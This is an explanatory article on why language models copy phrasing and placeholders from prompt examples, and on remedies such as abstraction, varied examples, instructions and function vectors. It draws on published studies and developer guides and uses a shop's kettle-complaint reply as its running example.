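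The description shares no three-word sequence with the sample reply, so the model has none of the sample's phrasing to copy. The main drawback is that the description doesn't convey the sample's tone. "We are sorry" and "Please accept our sincerest apologies for any inconvenience caused" both fit the description, but the shop may strongly dislike one of them.

Adding examples with varied wording does not remove any matches. The kettle reply is still in the prompt, and it is still the only example that contains "and a". Suppose the shop instead adds "We are sorry your coat never arrived, and a refund will reach your card on Friday." Now "replacement" and "refund" have each followed "and a" once, and the model has to use the complaint to choose between them. If induction causes the copying, varying the wording should therefore help less than varying what follows the *same* wording. Adding examples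 makes the prompt longer, and very mixed wording also gives the model less evidence of the shop's usual style.

Replacing the sample with an instruction loses everything the shop didn't think to write down, such as tone and length. But an instruction can also add information. The shop can use a short rule to explain when to give a refund, which one kettle reply can't show, and can define "K1" and "K2" in a sentence. Ali and colleagues tested task descriptions combined with pruning, but they kept the examples in the prompt, so their test doesn't show how well an instruction works alone.

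### Why a model might copy a placeholder

The induction circuit treats a placeholder like any other sequence of tokens. Once the model has written "We are sorry about", an induction head would promote an opening bracket, because a bracket follows those words in the template. Using the template in several examples could make this worse, because every copy has "[PROBLEM]" at that point, where real replies would mention different things, such as a kettle, a coat and a lamp.

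A capable model will probably treat brackets as blanks to fill in most of the time, but a lapse can be awkward. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) includes a template in which a web agent (a model that operates websites) tells its user, "The distance between FROM_LOCATION and TO_LOCATION is DISTANCE". The paper doesn't report any case of an agent sending that message with the placeholders unfilled.

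Software can catch copied placeholders, unlike copied promises. No correct reply to the customer contains a square bracket, so the shop could search for brackets before sending, or forbid them while the model writes. This is one of the few cases where banning a token does no harm. Neither method would catch "We are sorry about the problem, and a remedy will follow", in which the model has copied the placeholders as ordinary words.

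### Examples that resemble the query

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured copying more directly than the other studies in this group. They wanted to build examples for classification without labelled data. For each query, they took similar sentences from a large collection of text and gave each a random label, on the theory that examples mainly show a model what the inputs and labels look like. This failed when the sentences were too similar to the query, because the model tended to adopt the label of the closest one. They called this the copying effect.

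One experiment measured copying by putting an exact copy of the query among the examples. The queries were product reviews with two possible labels. When the copy had the wrong label, GPT-J chose that label 73.9% of the time, and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, did so 81.7% of the time. With ordinary, correctly labelled examples, the two models got only about 15% of these reviews wrong, so copying explains most of the wrong choices. When the copy had the right label, the models chose it 90.8% and 94.2% of the time, but those figures are weak evidence of copying because the models would usually have been right anyway.

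The measurement is slightly less direct than it looks, because Lyu and colleagues compared how probable the *review* was after each label, not how probable each label was after the review. The models' scores favoured whichever label had appeared next to the same text, but the models didn't write the label.

Lyu and colleagues then replaced the most similar sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which usually shares its subject and style but not its wording. They also replaced the labels with synonyms, so that the examples were labelled "good" and "bad" while the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". The figures below show average accuracy, in per cent, on six datasets with 16 examples per prompt. "Direct" is ordinary scoring, and "reversed" is the method that scores the review.

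| Model and scoring | No examples | Closest sentences, original labels | Both changes | Real examples, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, reversed | 61.0 | 58.5 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, direct | 54.8 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, reversed | 43.7 | 55.1 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, direct | 42.8 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 |

The changes added 5.1 to 11.4 points on three more datasets from a domain that the text collection didn't cover. On the product reviews, using the closest sentences without the changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-J with reversed scoring from 73.2% with no examples to 62.1%. With both changes, its accuracy was 80.1%.

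Lyu and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their method beats using no examples on every dataset. On a set of tweets with direct scoring, GPT-J scored 39.5% without examples and 20.5% with both changes. Always giving the most common label would have scored 38.1%.

These accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain comes from less copying, but two further experiments help with that. In one, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated random words. These worked better than the original labels, even though they carried no information about the task, and synonyms worked better still. Removing the exact match therefore helped more than losing the labels' information hurt, and synonyms restored some of that information.

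In the other experiment, the researchers zeroed the attention heads most responsible for copying, which they found with the method that Halawi and colleagues later published. If copying from a set of examples lowers accuracy, removing those heads should raise it. Accuracy rose for every version, but most for the closest sentences with their original labels and much less for versions with synonyms. This is good evidence that the rewritten examples cause less copying, although the researchers measured accuracy rather than copying itself, and the heads may do other things.

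The labels in these experiments were random, so copying from the closest example could help only by luck. When the examples are correct, the closest one is often the best guide, and Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that choosing examples similar to the query improves accuracy. If a customer writes that her toaster arrived cracked, the shop wants the model to reuse the remedy from the kettle reply. Copying is risky when a complaint sounds like the kettle complaint but calls for something else, for example when the customer cracked the kettle herself.

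Synonyms also don't transfer easily to free writing. In classification, a program limits the model's answer to "great" or "terrible", so the model can't copy the synonym "good" from an example, as it could when writing freely. Lyu and colleagues tested only single-sentence classification and left text generation to future work.

### Symbols in worked reasoning

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tested placeholders in longer examples. Their prompts contained worked solutions, which lead a model to reason in steps before it answers. They replaced the specific content, so that "Shawn started with 5 toys" became "Shawn started with α toys", and changed the question in the same way. In a separate test, they replaced the content with real but unusual values, such as fractions, invented athletes or dates after the year 3000. These are the results for PaLM, a Google model with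 62 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Task | No worked steps | Original steps | Placeholders | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| Is a sports sentence plausible? | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 79.7 |
| Working out a date | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 80.0 |

The placeholders kept at least 90% of the benefit of the worked steps in maths, sports and sorting, but only 43% in the date task. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols mostly don't matter, which overstates the result for the date task.

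The wording of the examples suggests a reason. The maths examples use a different Greek letter for each quantity, so the reader can still follow which numbers go into a sum. The date example uses "DATE" for both today's date and the date 24 hours later, so it no longer shows the calculation it was supposed to demonstrate. Using real dates in the 31st century instead kept almost all of the benefit.

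How much content the placeholders replace also matters. In the sports examples, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh kept the player's name and the sport and replaced only the activity with a placeholder. When they replaced more, the sentences became vague and ungrammatical, and accuracy fell to 53.0%, about chance for a yes-or-no question. In every task, deleting the symbols removed the gain from worked steps.

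For the kettle reply, these results suggest using a different placeholder for each thing. The template "We are sorry about [DETAIL], and [DETAIL]" would be equivalent to the date example.

Another of their tests shows a kind of copying that an overlap count would miss. They changed the people and objects in the worked solutions but not in the questions, so a question about Shawn's toys came with a solution about Teddy's cookies. PaLM's accuracy in maths fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, and it began to make the same kind of substitution itself, such as writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. No example contained that mistake. The model had picked up the mismatch as part of the pattern, which is a good reason to rewrite the complaint and the reply together.

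Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh measured how many problems PaLM solved, not how much wording it copied from the examples. Their results show that a model can learn from an abstracted example, at least on tasks it can already partly do, but they don't show that abstraction reduces copying. The paper also doesn't report how often Greek letters appeared in the answers.

### Abstracted routines for web agents

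Web agents give a more practical comparison, because people often show them trajectories, which are records of earlier tasks that contain the user's request and each action the agent took. Agent Workflow Memory has a model extract short routines from successful trajectories and replace specific details with variables. For example, a record of buying dry cat food yields a routine for finding a "{product-name}" on Amazon.

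Wang and colleagues compared these workflows with concrete trajectories from which they had only removed duplicates and invalid steps. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working websites, GPT-4 succeeded in 35.5% of tasks with workflows and 35.6% with concrete trajectories. Workflows saved a little effort, at 5.9 steps per task against 6.3. On Mind2Web, which checks each step against a recorded solution, workflows did slightly better:

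| Examples given to GPT-4 on Mind2Web | Right page element | Whole step right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete trajectories | 49.5% | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| Abstracted workflows | 50.6% | 45.1% | 4.8% |

The difference was larger in a comparison with Synapse, an earlier method that retrieves the most relevant full examples. With GPT-3.5, abstracted workflows raised the share of correct steps from 30.6% to 34.6%.

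Wang and colleagues suggest that concrete examples bias an agent towards page elements like those in the examples. This is plausible, and it would be a form of copying, but they didn't count how often an agent chose such an element by mistake. Besides being more abstract, workflows are shorter than full trajectories and cover sub-tasks that recur often, and either difference might account for a gain of one or two points.

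Models asked to replace specific details with placeholders often missed some. One published workflow for GitLab has a variable for the repository name but still includes an instruction to click element 311, a number taken from one particular page. An agent that copies this number on a page with different numbering will click the wrong element. Anyone who asks a model to write placeholders should check for details it didn't replace.

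Agents can also follow an abstracted example too closely. Placeholders replace details such as "cat food" but keep the order of the steps. On Mind2Web, GPT-4 with workflows scored 57.3 on choosing the right action for an element, compared with 60.6 for MindAct, a method without workflows. Wang and colleagues think the workflows may have led agents to take actions that didn't suit the current page, and say agents have trouble recognising when to depart from the guidance.

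Another test compared descriptions with concrete detail. GPT-3.5 got 34.6% of steps correct with workflows that described each page in words, 33.8% with workflows that showed its code, and 32.9% with workflows that did both. The code had been shortened, and 47% of the time it contained none of the correct elements, so these results are weak evidence of how descriptions compare with accurate detail.

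These experiments all used models that are now several generations old, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest. Newer research on agent memory still uses the idea but hasn't settled how abstract a stored example should be. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, prefers abstracted strategies to raw trajectories because trajectories may be noisy or tied to their context. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) favours concrete tips drawn from particular runs, including failed ones. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a library of workflows has a benefit unrelated to copying. It stays compact because it grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of past runs.

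No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare abstracted, varied and omitted examples in a current model while counting copied text. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving a model the same few hundred complaints with each version of the prompt. They would count the word sequences that its replies share with the original kettle reply, using the instruction-only version as the baseline. People would also have to judge whether each reply offered the right remedy.

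### Dropping the examples but keeping their effect

At the far end of this approach, the prompt contains no example and no description, and the information from the examples enters the network directly. This is possible with Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which sum the average outputs of the function-vector heads for a task. They give the model a bare query, such as a single word, and add the task's function vector $v_t$ to the model's own vector at the last position of some layer $\ell$:

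$$\tilde h_\ell=h_\ell+v_t$$

The vector should contain little of the examples' wording, because averaging over many prompts with different examples tends to cancel particular answers and keep what the prompts share. A task vector works similarly, but it usually replaces the model's own vector instead of adding to it.

Todd and colleagues tested this on six simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and translating single words into French. Adding one vector to a query with no examples raised average accuracy from about 6% to about 58% in GPT-J, and from about 8% to about 84% in Llama 2 70B. GPT-J's accuracy was higher still, at about 91%, when the prompt also included examples with shuffled answers. Those examples still show what an answer looks like, so many of GPT-J's errors without examples may have been errors of format.

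The method is less reliable for tasks that combine several operations. Todd and colleagues found that adding two vectors together triggered a combined task in some cases but not others. A customer reply combines many requirements, including an apology, a remedy that fits the complaint and a certain tone.

There are other reasons to doubt that a function vector could replace the kettle example. Such a vector mostly triggers something the model has already learned, such as forming a plural, and the shop's refund policy is not in the model's weights. Codes such as "K1" and "K2" would probably fail for the same reason. The shop would also need many sample replies to average over, because a vector from a single reply might encode the kettle as well as the task. Using a function vector also means changing the network's internal vectors, so the shop would lose the main practical advantage of rewriting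 a prompt, which is being able to use a closed model.

### What developers report and advise

Companies that build models and agents have reported some of these problems in use. Their reports give no copying rates and don't compare prompts, so they are better evidence that the problems occur than that a given remedy works.

The clearest report comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model from April 2025. OpenAI observed that models given sample phrases can use them verbatim and start to sound repetitive, and the guide lists this as a common failure. It advises telling the model to vary the phrases but gives no figures for how well that works.

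In the guide, OpenAI's prompt for a fictional phone company gives the model phrases to use before looking something up, including "Let me check that for you—one moment, please" and "I'll retrieve the latest details for you now." The prompt tells the model to rely on these phrases but feel free to vary them. When asked about the cost of using a phone in France, GPT-4.1 combined parts of the two: "Let me check the latest details for you—one moment, please."

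The model varied the phrases by splicing two of them together. Seven of the nine three-word sequences in its sentence (78%) appear in one of the two samples, though no shared run is longer than five words. The copying is harmless here because the prompt invited the model to reuse the phrases and the sentence makes sense. But it suggests that a shop that asks a model to "vary the wording" may get a rearrangement of its samples, which would still contain any wrong promise in them.

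OpenAI's later guides emphasize describing the result more. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe a good answer, and warns that detailed instructions carried over from older prompts can make answers mechanical. For customer-facing agents built on GPT-5.1, OpenAI advises developers to define a persona, which would set the tone without sample sentences. Both recommendations are similar to the description and instruction versions of the kettle example, though neither is specifically about copying.

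Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5, still recommends examples. It suggests three to five, varied enough that the model "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". It also advises developers to put examples inside tags so that the model can tell them apart from instructions. It doesn't describe any failure that led to this advice.

The same page recommends examples that closely mirror the actual use case. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that similar inputs encourage copying, but their labels were random, whereas a developer's examples should be correct. A sensible compromise is to include pairs of similar complaints with different remedies, such as a kettle that arrived cracked and a kettle that the customer dropped. The examples then resemble real complaints, but copying the remedy from the most similar one no longer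 reliably gives the right answer.

Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, reports that its agent imitated its own earlier actions, which stayed in the prompt along with their results. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), the company's co-founder writes that when the agent reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because earlier ones looked that way. The model treated these actions much like examples, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. According to Ji, this led to drift, overgeneralisation and sometimes invented facts.

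Manus responded by adding small variations to the record of past steps, such as different templates, alternative phrasing and slight changes in order or formatting. Ji writes that this helps break the pattern but gives no measurements. The résumé case resembles self-repetition as much as copying from examples, since the agent was imitating its own output.

Ji also reports a case where earlier text discouraged repetition. When the agent's failed actions stayed in the prompt with the error messages, it became less likely to try them again. If that is right, a shop might benefit somewhat from showing the kettle reply, marked as a mistake, next to a complaint it doesn't fit. But the wrong promise would then be in the prompt twice, so this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

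Variation can also make an agent more expensive to run. Providers charge less for the part of a prompt that is unchanged since the previous step, because they can reuse stored computation. Ji gives prices for Claude Sonnet of $0.30 per million stored tokens and $3 per million new ones, and notes that changing one token means paying the full price for everything after it. An agent that reworded its whole history at every step would lose most of that saving. Manus's approach is affordable only if the agent varies each entry when first recording it and doesn't change it afterward.
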